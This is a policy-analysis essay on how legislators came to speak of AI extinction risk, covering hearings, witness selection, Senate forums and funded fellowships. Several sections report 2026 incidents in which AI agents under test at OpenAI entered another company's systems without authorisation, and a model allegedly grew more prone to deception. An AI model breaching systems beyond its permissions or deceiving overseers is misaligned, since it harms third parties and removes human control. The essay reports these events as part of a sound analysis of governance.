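The bill that followed in March, which Sanders wrote with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, would have stopped data centre construction until national safeguards were in place. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the safeguards were to protect workers, consumers, communities, privacy, civil rights and the environment. Sanders also wanted Bezos to testify about plans to replace workers with robots.

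In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Senator Sanders's office, Ocasio-Cortez said that Congress had a moral duty to stop the expansion of data centres until it had a framework to address "the existential harm AI poses to our society". Her statement is about harm to communities and putting humanity before profit, so "existential" may not mean extinction. Anyone who counts how often politicians use the word, by hand or with a language model, will overestimate how many accept the safety researchers' framing.

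Yvette Clarke, a Democratic representative from New York, has stayed closer to the concerns of AI ethics researchers. She introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, before the argument about extinction had reached Congress, and again in 2022 and 2023. The bill would make companies assess automated systems for bias and other harms, and its later versions cover decisions in areas such as housing, credit and employment. The bill's subject stayed the same after the open letters of 2023. Her record is a useful check on the other cases, because legislators who keep the same priorities get less news coverage than those who change them.

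### European parliamentarians and Stuart Russell

The best recent evidence from Europe comes from a meeting in Brussels in February 2026. The only detailed account of it, *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, is by PauseAI, a participant that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Russell told members of the European Parliament that the world was "on a trajectory towards a loss of control" and that most experts put the chance of extinction from superintelligence between 10% and 50%. The second claim is his reading of expert opinion, which AI ethics researchers in particular would dispute.

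Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member, responded that "something terrible might happen" unless the pace of development was regulated, and thanked PauseAI's chief executive for "sharing the worries I have". Saskia Bricmont of Belgium saw political momentum towards a moratorium and credited the companies' own chief executives with the "wake-up call". Brando Benifei of Italy, who had helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, called loss of control a real threat.

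None of the members PauseAI quotes used the word "extinction", although Russell had just given them a probability for it. Kolář's thanks suggest that he was already worried before the meeting. Politicians can overstate present and near-term harms as well as distant ones. Benifei spent part of the meeting on employment, and cited the International Monetary Fund as predicting that AI would replace 60% of roles in advanced economies. The IMF had said that AI might *affect* about 60% of jobs there, and that roughly half of those could benefit.

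### After the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing entered another company's systems without authorisation. Later disclosures showed that the problem went beyond this case. The first congressional responses were mostly about corporate responsibility. In an August letter to OpenAI, published by Representative Casar's office (2026), a group of House members said that Congress must hold hearings, investigate the company's culpability and create federal guardrails. They mentioned the serious risks of frontier AI, but also asked about negligence and unreleased records, as they might have after an accident at a chemical plant.

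Talk of human survival became much more prominent in the second week of September. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced his resignation and said the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) says lawmakers seemed to be responding to him as well as to the breach.

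According to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), Hawley wrote in a letter to Altman that more experts were warning of existential risks and that, "just this week", three Anthropic researchers had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The letter opened an investigation by the disaster-management subcommittee he chairs and included 16 questions for OpenAI to answer by 1 October. He told the company he would also examine "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", CyberScoop reported.

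Hawley used the careful word "allegations" and reported what researchers feared without saying how likely he thought it was. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) also quotes questions from the letter that he could have asked in 2023, about how to protect the personal data of millions of Americans and who is liable "when AI goes rogue". He went further than his evidence when he wrote that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue, because the independent assessment he relied on had not determined when the company found out. OpenAI replied to the senators' enquiries that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

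On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal wrote to Altman "with serious alarm" (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He objected to reported limits on independent audits and to changes that he believed had made OpenAI's newest model harder to audit and more prone to deception. In May 2023, he had thanked Altman for being constructive and hoped that other companies would follow Altman's example.

Sanders announced the same week that he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, would sponsor it in the House. The bill they unveiled on 23 September included a new Cabinet-level department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing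 nuclear weapons (Global News, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*). The bill is far more drastic than the halt to data centres that Sanders had proposed in March, which would have limited the industry's physical expansion rather than forbidding a kind of AI outright.

### Hinton's closed briefing

On 16 September Sanders hosted a private briefing at the Capitol for members of both chambers. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the three speakers he had lined up: Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work underlying modern AI; Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the July incident. All three are well known for taking existential risk seriously.

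Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set up safeguards. He compared the July incident, in which agents broke into computer systems, to a "little Chernobyl". He also argued that AI systems had begun to design better AI systems, so development would get out of control unless people slowed it down. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) relays these comments from NBC News. His warning about humanity's future rested more on where the technology was heading than on the harm already done.

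SBS News' *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), a South Korean broadcaster's summary of NBC and AFP coverage, reports that Sanders had invited both parties, but nearly everyone who attended was a Democrat. The only Republican was Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana. Afterwards Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, said that people had only the last few minutes left to keep meaningful control of such agents. Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior species that endangered humanity would be enough to take the matter seriously, but he doubted that Congress was ready to attempt a global solution.

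Kennedy's argument, familiar among safety researchers, is that even a small probability of catastrophe justifies action if the loss would be great enough. Critics object that the same reasoning could justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined disaster, unless someone can show that the probability is closer to 1% than to one in a billion.

Three years after signing a one-sentence statement about extinction, Lieu used the incident to argue for a "kill switch" bill that he had introduced with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican representative from Texas. The bill would require developers of powerful models to keep the technical ability to halt them or shut them down, and it would give the government a procedure for ordering a shutdown. Lieu called the events a crazy science-fiction scenario that had really happened, according to *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka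 konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet.

The briefing probably changed less than the attention it received suggests. Hawley and Blumenthal had written their letters a week earlier, and Sanders had already announced his bill. By 14 September some House Democrats were asking the Speaker to delay the coming recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). As early as April, before the July incident, members at a House roundtable had talked about existential dangers. Most of Hinton's listeners already wanted to act, and he gave them a deadline and a memorable comparison. Sanders said he sensed growing urgency among members, but he was the host and had a bill to promote.

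The incidents restarted negotiations, bringing party leaders and the relevant committees back to older proposals for regulation, according to SBS News. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped to advance a bill, particularly on catastrophic risks, but that agreement between the parties remained uncertain. The House left for recess anyway. The headline of Gold and Wu's (2026) report, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, fairly described the situation that month.

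Sanders went further in a Senate speech on 2 December, calling AI a "national emergency" that threatened "the very future existence of the human race", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Amodei had just announced that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models for fear that people could lose control of them. Sanders cited new warnings like this one, along with recent disruptions to banking and air travel that he thought might be the start of worse breakdowns. He still talked about jobs, privacy, children and democracy, but now introduced them as dangers short of total destruction. He conceded that his critics might be right and AI might develop safely, but said that he would "rather be safe than sorry". He planned to reintroduce his bill in January, when the new Congress begins.

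### Rival explanations

Regret over social media is the explanation legislators offer most readily. Blumenthal mentioned it at both hearings in 2023. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, told the May witnesses that the government had given online platforms breathing space and that he did not want to repeat the mistake. The regret seems sincere, and it led directly to the bill on Section 230. Blumenthal felt it just as strongly, though, when his worst fear was unemployment as when it was extinction, so it can explain why he wanted to regulate early but not why he changed his mind about what to regulate against.

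There is even less evidence that using chatbots led legislators to speak of extinction. Blumenthal's cloned voice impressed and disturbed him, but it made him think of political disinformation. A senator who tried a chatbot in 2023 could see that software writes fluent speeches, but he could not easily learn from it that a future system might resist being turned off, so he had to hear that from someone else.

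It is unclear whether legislators who spoke of extinction were responding to their constituents' fears. Blumenthal said that ordinary people were fascinated by machines out of control, and he may well have been telling the truth, although his own demonstration in May had, as he acknowledged, frightened many who heard it. Sanders invited Vermonters to send him their opinions on AI in 2026, but he published his own in the same appeal, *Sen. Sanders seeks Vermonters’ views on AI, robotics technology*, and had introduced his moratorium bill before he asked. The polling he cited in December was about data centres and the lack of regulation, so it shows public support for his policies, but not that voters share his fear of extinction.

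The incidents of 2026 best explain the timing of that year's letters and bills, but they cannot explain what Blumenthal, Romney and Lieu said in 2023. A break-in by AI agents also does not by itself suggest extinction. The House members who wrote in August treated it largely as a company's failure, and Hawley cited researchers' estimates when he wanted to connect it with human survival. Expert warnings probably helped lawmakers see the break-in as part of a larger danger, while also becoming harder to dismiss as science fiction once it had happened.

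Party competition mattered more in September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, than it had in 2023. Democrats filled Sanders's briefing and demanded that the House stay in session. But Hawley, a Republican, led the investigation of OpenAI, and both his 2025 bill and Lieu's kill-switch bill had sponsors from each party. When Kennedy asked the Senate to pass a separate kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, Rand Paul of Kentucky, a fellow Republican, blocked it. Paul's objection was the closest any of these legislators came to rejecting the warnings, though a senator can refuse to pass a bill without debate and still accept that the danger is real.

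## Who is invited to testify

Blumenthal and Romney both said that expert testimony had reinforced their fears about AI. In the US Congress, choosing those experts is mainly the job of a committee's chair. The political scientists Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You describe the procedure in *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2022). Members and their staff identify possible witnesses, and those in the majority party may recommend people, but the chair decides whom to invite. Since 1970 the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. A committee may invite as many people as it likes. Most are eager to testify, and the committee can subpoena those who are not.

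Committees hold hearings to collect information on legislation, oversee federal agencies, investigate events and, in the Senate, examine the president's nominees. Sometimes the chair wants to learn from the witnesses. In *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You give the example of Lamar Alexander, who called a panel of witnesses on COVID-19 in March 2020 to help Congress decide how to respond. He said at the hearing that he believed most Americans were at low risk.

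Hearings are also public, so members use them to promote their party's agenda and justify their votes. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley used one to publicise a one-page framework of AI laws they would both support, according to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The senators had evidently agreed on the framework before hearing from one of their witnesses, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, who told them that ethical principles and transparency markers were "half-measures" without legal protections behind them.

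### Congressional witnesses from 1960 to 2018

Ban and colleagues collected the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. They sorted the witnesses into 18 types, such as corporations, labour unions and federal agencies, by matching affiliations against a list of more than a million organisations and then correcting the results by hand. They had no affiliation for 3.1% of witnesses. They used affiliation because a committee can easily see it, while a witness's politics are often unclear. It is a crude measure, since two witnesses of the same type, such as two professors, can hold very different views.

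Federal officials were the largest group, at 25% of witnesses. State and local government officials made up 11%, corporate witnesses 9%, and witnesses from universities and think tanks 8%. The share from universities and think tanks has gradually grown, but experts have far fewer chances to testify than in the 1970s because the total number of witnesses has fallen. House committees heard 29,665 people in the two-year Congress that began in 1977, and by the end of the period Congress was hearing about a fifth as many witnesses as at the peak.

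Ban and colleagues also tried to measure how much analysis each type of witness offers by counting words associated with reasoning and information in House transcripts. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious representatives used the lowest. However, the gap between officials and citizens was only about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. The method counts words without assessing the reasoning, so a witness who reasons badly in technical language can score well.

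Ban and colleagues found that, in House hearings on legislation, committees invited more federal officials, researchers and corporations when the hearing was not about a specific bill. When there was a bill to consider, committees called more witnesses in total and a wider range of them, especially from labour unions, trade associations and membership groups. Ban and colleagues' explanation is that a chair who has not yet taken a position is free to explore the subject, while a chair with a bill to pass needs to know who will support or oppose it.

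Party control matters too. When the president belonged to the other party, the share of federal officials among witnesses was 2.6 percentage points lower, and the share from universities and think tanks was about two points higher. Committees apparently replaced some of the president's experts with outside ones, mainly on subjects the president had made a priority, with little difference on others.

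The last condition is whether a committee has the staff to find experts. In 1995 a new Republican majority in the House abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised congressional committees on emerging technologies. In the committees that had relied on it most, the share of researchers among witnesses then dropped by at least 24% compared with other committees. The same reform cut committee staff, and Ban and colleagues suspect that the committees no longer had enough people to find scientists and prepare them to testify. The evidence is fairly weak, because only two committees counted as heavy users of the office. But if the explanation is right, an organisation that offers a committee a well-prepared expert is doing work that the committee may not be able to do itself.

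### Six Senate hearings on AI

No study of comparable size exists for AI, but Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Three covered rules and legislation in general, and the others covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach listed each witness's affiliation and category, then read through 15 hours of testimony, marking passages of one to six lines and grouping them into themes.

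Leach's list allows a comparison of these hearings with the baseline. The right-hand column below sorts the 21 witnesses by their organisation at the time, as Ban and colleagues would probably have done.

| Type of witness | All committees, 1960–2018 | "Oversight of AI", 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Business, including trade associations | 17% | 12 of 21 (57%) |
| Universities and think tanks | 8% | 7 (33%) |
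| Federal officials | 25% | 0 |
| State and local government | 11% | 1 (5%) |
| Non-profits and membership associations | 17% | 0 |
| Labour unions | 2% | 0 |
| Everyone else | 20% | 1 (5%) |

Two of these placements are judgement calls. Margaret Mitchell counts as a business witness because she worked for the AI company Hugging Face, and David Evan Harris counts as a university witness although he also advised a civic initiative. Moving either would not change the overall pattern.

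Business supplied more than three times its usual share of witnesses, and researchers about four times theirs. The lack of union witnesses makes some sense, since committees tend to call unions once there is a bill, and Blumenthal's subcommittee was mostly exploring what a law might contain. The lack of federal officials is harder to explain, because Democrats held both the Senate and the White House, which by Ban and colleagues' reasoning should have made officials welcome. Perhaps no agency yet had enough responsibility for AI to be an obvious choice. But 21 people at one subcommittee are too few to show how Congress as a whole chose its AI witnesses. Leach's sample leaves out the economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, who told a different Senate committee that automation accounts for more than half of the surge in American wage inequality (Tech Policy Press' *Senate Homeland Security Committee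 Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*).

### How many witnesses came from industry?

Leach writes that industry representatives "made up ten of sixteen participants" (63%), but also that 21 people testified, and the appendix names all 21. Ten of 21 is 48%, which is not a majority. The "sixteen" may come from a draft written before the last hearing, because the first five hearings had 17 witnesses, ten of whom the appendix labels as technology industry.

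The numerator is just as uncertain as the denominator. Five of the 21 witnesses have a label that combines the technology industry, present or past, with something else or describes only past employment there, and the result depends on what one does with them:

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Only people labelled "tech industry" and nothing else | 8 | 38% |
| Also Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, labelled academia and industry | 10 | 48% |
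| Also Mitchell, labelled AI ethics research and industry | 11 | 52% |
| Also Helen Toner and William Saunders, labelled as formerly industry | 13 | 62% |

Both 62% and 38% are defensible figures for industry's share of the participants, so whether industry dominated these hearings depends on which figure is used. None of these figures is high enough to justify Leach's word for that share, "overwhelmingly".

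The best count depends on its purpose. Eight is probably the closest count of witnesses who spoke for AI companies. Bengio and Marcus have publicly criticized AI development, so it would be odd to count either as a representative of the industry's interests. Saunders had left OpenAI and appeared at a hearing devoted to insiders' perspectives. If the question is whose experience shaped the discussion, 13 makes more sense, since people who have worked at these companies may keep some of the industry's assumptions even when they turn against their employers.

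Mitchell is the hardest witness to classify because she criticised large AI companies while working for a smaller one. Counting her as industry would remove the only witness with an ethics label from the ethics count.

Industry's share of witnesses is also of little use for comparing AI safety researchers with AI ethics researchers, and Leach has no category for safety research. All three witnesses at the July 2023 hearing had warned about severe risks, and no hearing had a comparable panel of ethics researchers. Committees did address the present harms that ethics researchers care about, and held whole hearings on journalism and election deepfakes, but most of the witnesses there were media executives and start-up founders.

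### Three shared understandings

Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up. One is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Sam Altman said OpenAI was building tools that might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but admitted that its current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification. Leach argues that promises like these make any present harm seem worth accepting, and that few people at the hearings asked who would benefit.

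Another belief is that AI is inevitable. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia told the subcommittee that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey used the same image. Leach objects that a senator who thinks nobody can stop a technology will not seriously consider slowing it down.

The third is what Leach calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building technology that reflects American values and that heavy regulation would be foreign to those values. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company Deep Media, contrasted America's "market-driven approach" with China's state-driven approach and Europe's rights-driven one. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware worried that China was building AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values, and he wanted AI that strengthened open markets and democracy.

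Leach shows convincingly that all three beliefs were present, but not that they dominated. Leach looked for understandings that rested on familiar visions of technological progress or on industry's idea of the public interest, and quotes examples without saying how many passages fell under each. A reader looking for fear in the same testimony would find plenty of it, including Blumenthal's remarks about human extinction. The three beliefs may have been less common than the view that AI is dangerous.

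Some of the quotations also support more than one reading. Leach cites Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion as a sign that belief in great benefits had spread beyond industry. Russell did say the upside could be enormous, but he also called the sum "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward", which to a safety researcher is a reason to expect companies to keep going when they should stop.

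Leach also goes too far in claiming that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider regulation limiting the companies' power. Blumenthal did reject a pause, but he had called for licences and a new agency in July.

### The AI Insight Forums

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, said that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" would not be enough for AI. He announced AI Insight Forums, where invited guests would talk with senators in private. Schumer, another Democrat and two Republicans hosted nine forums between September and December. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) records the guests and what they were willing to say afterwards.

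| Session | Subject | Guests | Who came |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening session | 22 | About 60% from well-known technology companies |
| 2 | Innovation | 21 | Investors and company founders, with academics and civil rights groups |
| 3 | Workforce | 15 | Five from unions, four from the technology industry, three academics, three from think tanks |
| 4 | High-impact uses | 16 | Banks, health software and facial recognition firms, with several ethics researchers |
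| 5 | Democracy and elections | 18 | Technology companies, civil rights groups and think tanks, with two state officials |
| 6 | Privacy and liability | 16 | Consumer and legal groups, companies, one union |
| 7 | Transparency and copyright | 19 | News, music and film organisations, three unions |
| 8 | Severe risks and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 | Safety researchers, AI developers, investors, critics of AI's present harms |
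| 9 | National security | 21 | Mostly technology and defence companies, with two civil liberties groups and one union |

The nine figures add up to 165 places, but some people attended more than once. Miller says only two guests did. The guest lists show Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, at the first and last sessions, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the union federation, at the second and eighth. A partial guest list for the first session from CDIA, a trade association for the consumer data industry, adds two more repeat guests, the heads of the defence contractor Palantir and an aerospace trade group. The total was therefore at most 161 people, which fits the "more than 150 experts" that the hosts later reported in the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*.

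Miller counted 108 guests across the first six sessions, of whom 44 (41%) were from industry, nearly 40 were from civil society and 14 were academics. "Civil society" here includes unions, civil rights groups and think tanks of the left and the right, some of which oppose each other on nearly every question about regulation.

### Raji's criticism and the closed doors

The guest list drew criticism before the first session. On 31 August Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley and one of the guests, posted that there was "a severe underrepresentation of civil society, academia and advocacy groups". She suspected that many people in government wrongly assumed such groups knew less about the technology. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* quoted her post and also quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former White House adviser, who said "we don't let the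 fox design the henhouse".

Raji was right about the first session, where executives were a clear majority of the guests. Fortune (2023) overstated this by describing the guests as only powerful technology executives, since Raji, the ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury and Maya Wiley, who leads a coalition of civil rights groups, also attended. According to MIT Technology Review's *An inside look at Congress’s first AI regulation forum* (2023), Raji came away thinking that the day had done more to inform and rally senators than to work out policy, and that the chief executives had exaggerated what AI could do.

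The hosts do not seem to have answered Raji directly. In his account of the day, published in The Reporter's *Sen. Young & colleagues hold first AI Insight Forum with tech leaders*, Senator Todd Young emphasised that the whole Senate could attend and that guests included leaders in research, education and civil society. The later guest lists did more to address Raji's point. Venkatasubramanian, Alondra Nelson and Max Tegmark attended the second session. The fourth included Mitchell, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who studies AI products that do not work, and Julia Stoyanovich, who directs a centre for responsible AI at New York University. Stoyanovich told Miller that she was unhappy with the balance of the first forum, "perhaps the most visible", but glad that later ones were more diverse.

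Stoyanovich's remark about visibility matters because attendance varied widely between sessions. More than 65 senators came to the first, but only two besides the four hosts came to any part of the eighth, on severe risks. Guests at the first session could address about two-thirds of the Senate, while Bengio and Russell, who spoke at the eighth, reached six senators at most. Averaging the guest lists over all nine sessions therefore makes the series look more balanced than it was for most senators.

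Raji complained about who got in, while others objected to the closed format. Senators could not ask questions at the first session, and reporters could not attend. Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". But a participant told Fortune that the senators present were trying to learn and that nobody was after a partisan "zinger" for television. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, had expected the first session to be a "nothingburger" but said she had learned a lot.

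Senators probably ask more honest questions without cameras, but outsiders cannot check what anyone told the senators. Senator Chuck Schumer's office published *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, which links to the guests' prepared statements, and similar pages for other sessions. These statements leave out the discussion, which was the reason for holding forums instead of hearings.

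Counting guests also doesn't show how much each one spoke. The fourth session had two hours for 16 guests, or seven and a half minutes each if no senator spoke. Several people in the room told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, who runs the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable share of the time. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to say more about unfair lending algorithms but ran out of time to raise her hand again.

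Schumer opened the eighth session by asking all 17 guests to state, in 30 seconds or less, their "p(doom)", or estimated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and their "p(hope)". Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a double-digit figure. Russell refused to give one because he thought the outcome depended on what people decided to do. He said afterwards that several guests had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Nobody can check his account without a transcript, and he was a party to the argument, but it is reasonable to worry about inviting investors to assess the dangers of their own investments.

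Okezue Bell, who leads a youth technology group called Fidutam, said the most contentious topic was whether human-level AI should be the main disaster to worry about. Some guests argued that dealing with near-term problems such as discrimination and disinformation would help prevent the larger ones. It was a rare case of safety researchers and people who worked on present harms answering each other in front of legislators, though few legislators attended.

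### Why an invitation does not prove influence

Blumenthal may have agreed with his July witnesses before he invited them, and the same could be true of other chairs. In *How Congress Gathers Information* (2025), Ban, Park and You write that legislators "strategically choose individuals and organizations that align with their legislative goals". If so, chairs and witnesses would tend to agree even if testimony never changed anyone's mind. Their data record invitations, so they cannot show what effect the testimony had.

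Leach also tries to show that senators repeated what industry witnesses had said, but the order of events undermines one of the main examples. Booker said at the first hearing, in May 2023, that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle. Leach quotes Dally before him, but Dally did not testify until the third hearing, in September, so Booker cannot have picked up the phrase from that testimony. Coons's remarks about Chinese values also came at the first hearing, long before Gupta's at the fifth. The cancer and climate example is better, because Altman spoke roughly two months before Blumenthal. But these were common claims about AI in 2023, and Blumenthal could have heard them almost anywhere.

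The proposed pause in AI development is the clearest case where experts were invited to testify but did not influence lawmakers. Bengio and Russell had both signed the letter calling for a pause, and both testified at the July 2023 hearing where Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush. Blumenthal spoke of extinction that day, but Bengio and Russell did not persuade him to accept the safety researchers' best-known remedy.

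Still, Ban and colleagues cite earlier case studies in which information from hearings affected the content of bills. To show that testimony on AI has done the same, a researcher would need something more specific than shared enthusiasm or fear, such as an unusual proposal that a witness made before any senator did and that then appeared in a bill. Comparing members who heard the testimony with similar members who did not would also help.

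Some of the most prominent invitations of 2026 came from bodies with little power to regulate AI companies. Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council, which does not write the laws their companies must follow. The New York City Council held a hearing on AI in October, but it cannot set national rules for frontier models. National lawmakers may still hear about these appearances through the news, which may be the main reason witnesses accept.

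## Fellows and think tanks that supply legislators with expertise

Fellows are experts who work in a legislator's office while an outside organisation pays their salaries. They can stay for a year or more, compared with the few hours a witness has with a committee. Fellowships are one form of legislative subsidy, the free information, drafting or labour that outside groups give to legislators who lack staff.

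Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explained why lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is to buy votes or change minds. They argued that legislators care about many issues but lack the time and staff to pursue them all, so a lobbyist who supplies research, political intelligence or labour helps allies do more of what they already wanted to do.

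Hall and Deardorff's model treats an office's time like a household's budget. Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time a week and spends 10 of them on AI. A lobbyist then provides a finished speech on AI that saves five hours. The model assumes the office keeps dividing its effort in the same proportions, so AI gains the equivalent of only half an hour and the rest of the saving goes to other issues. Lobbyists do better with what Hall and Deardorff call a matching grant, which is help that grows with the work the office puts in. An aide might drop another task to develop an amendment with the lobbyist. The office then gets more done on AI, and perhaps less on something else, although nobody there has changed their mind.

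The model also predicts that lobbyists will give the most help to their strongest allies, especially those with the power to get results, such as committee leaders, and will rarely help undecided legislators. Groups with no votes or campaign money to offer can still get access if their research is useful, which is encouraging for non-profits in both AI safety and AI ethics.

The law professor Lawrence Lessig saw a kind of corruption in this account, even though nobody in it takes a bribe. According to a summary by the journalist Matt Yglesias, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011), Lessig objected that help is available for some causes and not others, so legislators drift towards the parts of their agenda that people with money share. A senator who cared equally about biased lending software and engineered pandemics would get more done on pandemics if donors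 paid only for a biosecurity expert.

### Why Congress relies on outside experts

Congress had its own technical advisers until the Office of Technology Assessment closed in 1995. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, the office wrote about 750 reports in 23 years at the request of committee chairs, under a board of a dozen legislators balanced between the parties. By the end it cost $22 million a year, about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, who has argued for reviving it, thinks a successor would cost closer to $100 million.

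The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Congress also cannot match the salaries that AI companies pay, and few politicians want to ask for more staff because many voters think Congress already has too many.

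Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, told Transformer that aides often come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI. Kosar welcomes privately funded fellowships as a way to help such offices, but asks why Congress doesn't hire the experts itself. The fellowships may be part of the reason, because an office with a privately funded expert has less need to push for the budget to hire one.

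### How a fellowship works

The fellowship that has caused the most argument belongs to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit founded in 2022. It works as follows:

1. A donor provides the money. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows.
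2. Horizon selects and trains the fellows. For the 2026 group, applications closed in August 2025 and remote training ran from January to March, according to *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website.
3. Horizon matches fellows with hosts in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It says that it does not direct anyone to a particular congressional office.
4. Horizon pays the fellow, at a rate of $113,000 a year in the 2026 programme. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits cover such salaries, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico's investigation of October 2023.
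5. The fellow works under the host's direction. Open Philanthropy's website said the work would include "drafting legislation" and educating members and colleagues about technology.

Because the host directs the work, donors have less control over a fellow than over a lobbyist. The Horizon AI fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Senator Todd Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had only limited involvement in AI. In Hall and Deardorff's terms, a donor who pays for a fellow risks freeing up staff time that the office then uses for other issues. The fellow's training limits that risk, since a biosecurity specialist will usually be most useful on biosecurity.

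### What Politico found in 2023

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Young, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, the three senators who hosted the AI Insight Forums with Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI. At least two Horizon fellows appeared in photographs from the first forum.

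Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict these placements, because all four senators cared about AI and had the power to act on it. But the placements are weak evidence of a plan to target those senators. The offices working hardest on AI laws also had the most use for an AI expert and were probably the most eager to take one.

Fellowships were a small part of what Open Philanthropy spent. These are the largest grants to American organisations working on AI policy or AI risk for which Politico gave amounts:

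| Recipient | Amount | When and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $97 million | $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021 |
| RAND | $15.5 million | $5.5 million for AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity, in spring 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 |
| Horizon | Nearly $3 million | 2022, for the first fellows |

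CSET received more than 30 times as much as Horizon, but not all of that money funded warnings about existential risk. CSET's spokesperson said that the organisation chose its own research and that some of its researchers emphasised AI's real-world harms.

Think tanks can also take a proposal directly to congressional staff. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, the RAND scientist whose later testimony added to Romney's fears, emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional aides from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final.

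Alstott's email is better evidence of an attempt to influence policy than a list of placements, because it contained a specific proposal and came before Blumenthal called for licences in July. But Sam Altman also urged Congress to license AI developers, so Blumenthal could have taken the idea from Altman, Alstott or somebody else.

### Conflicts of interest, disclosure and licensing

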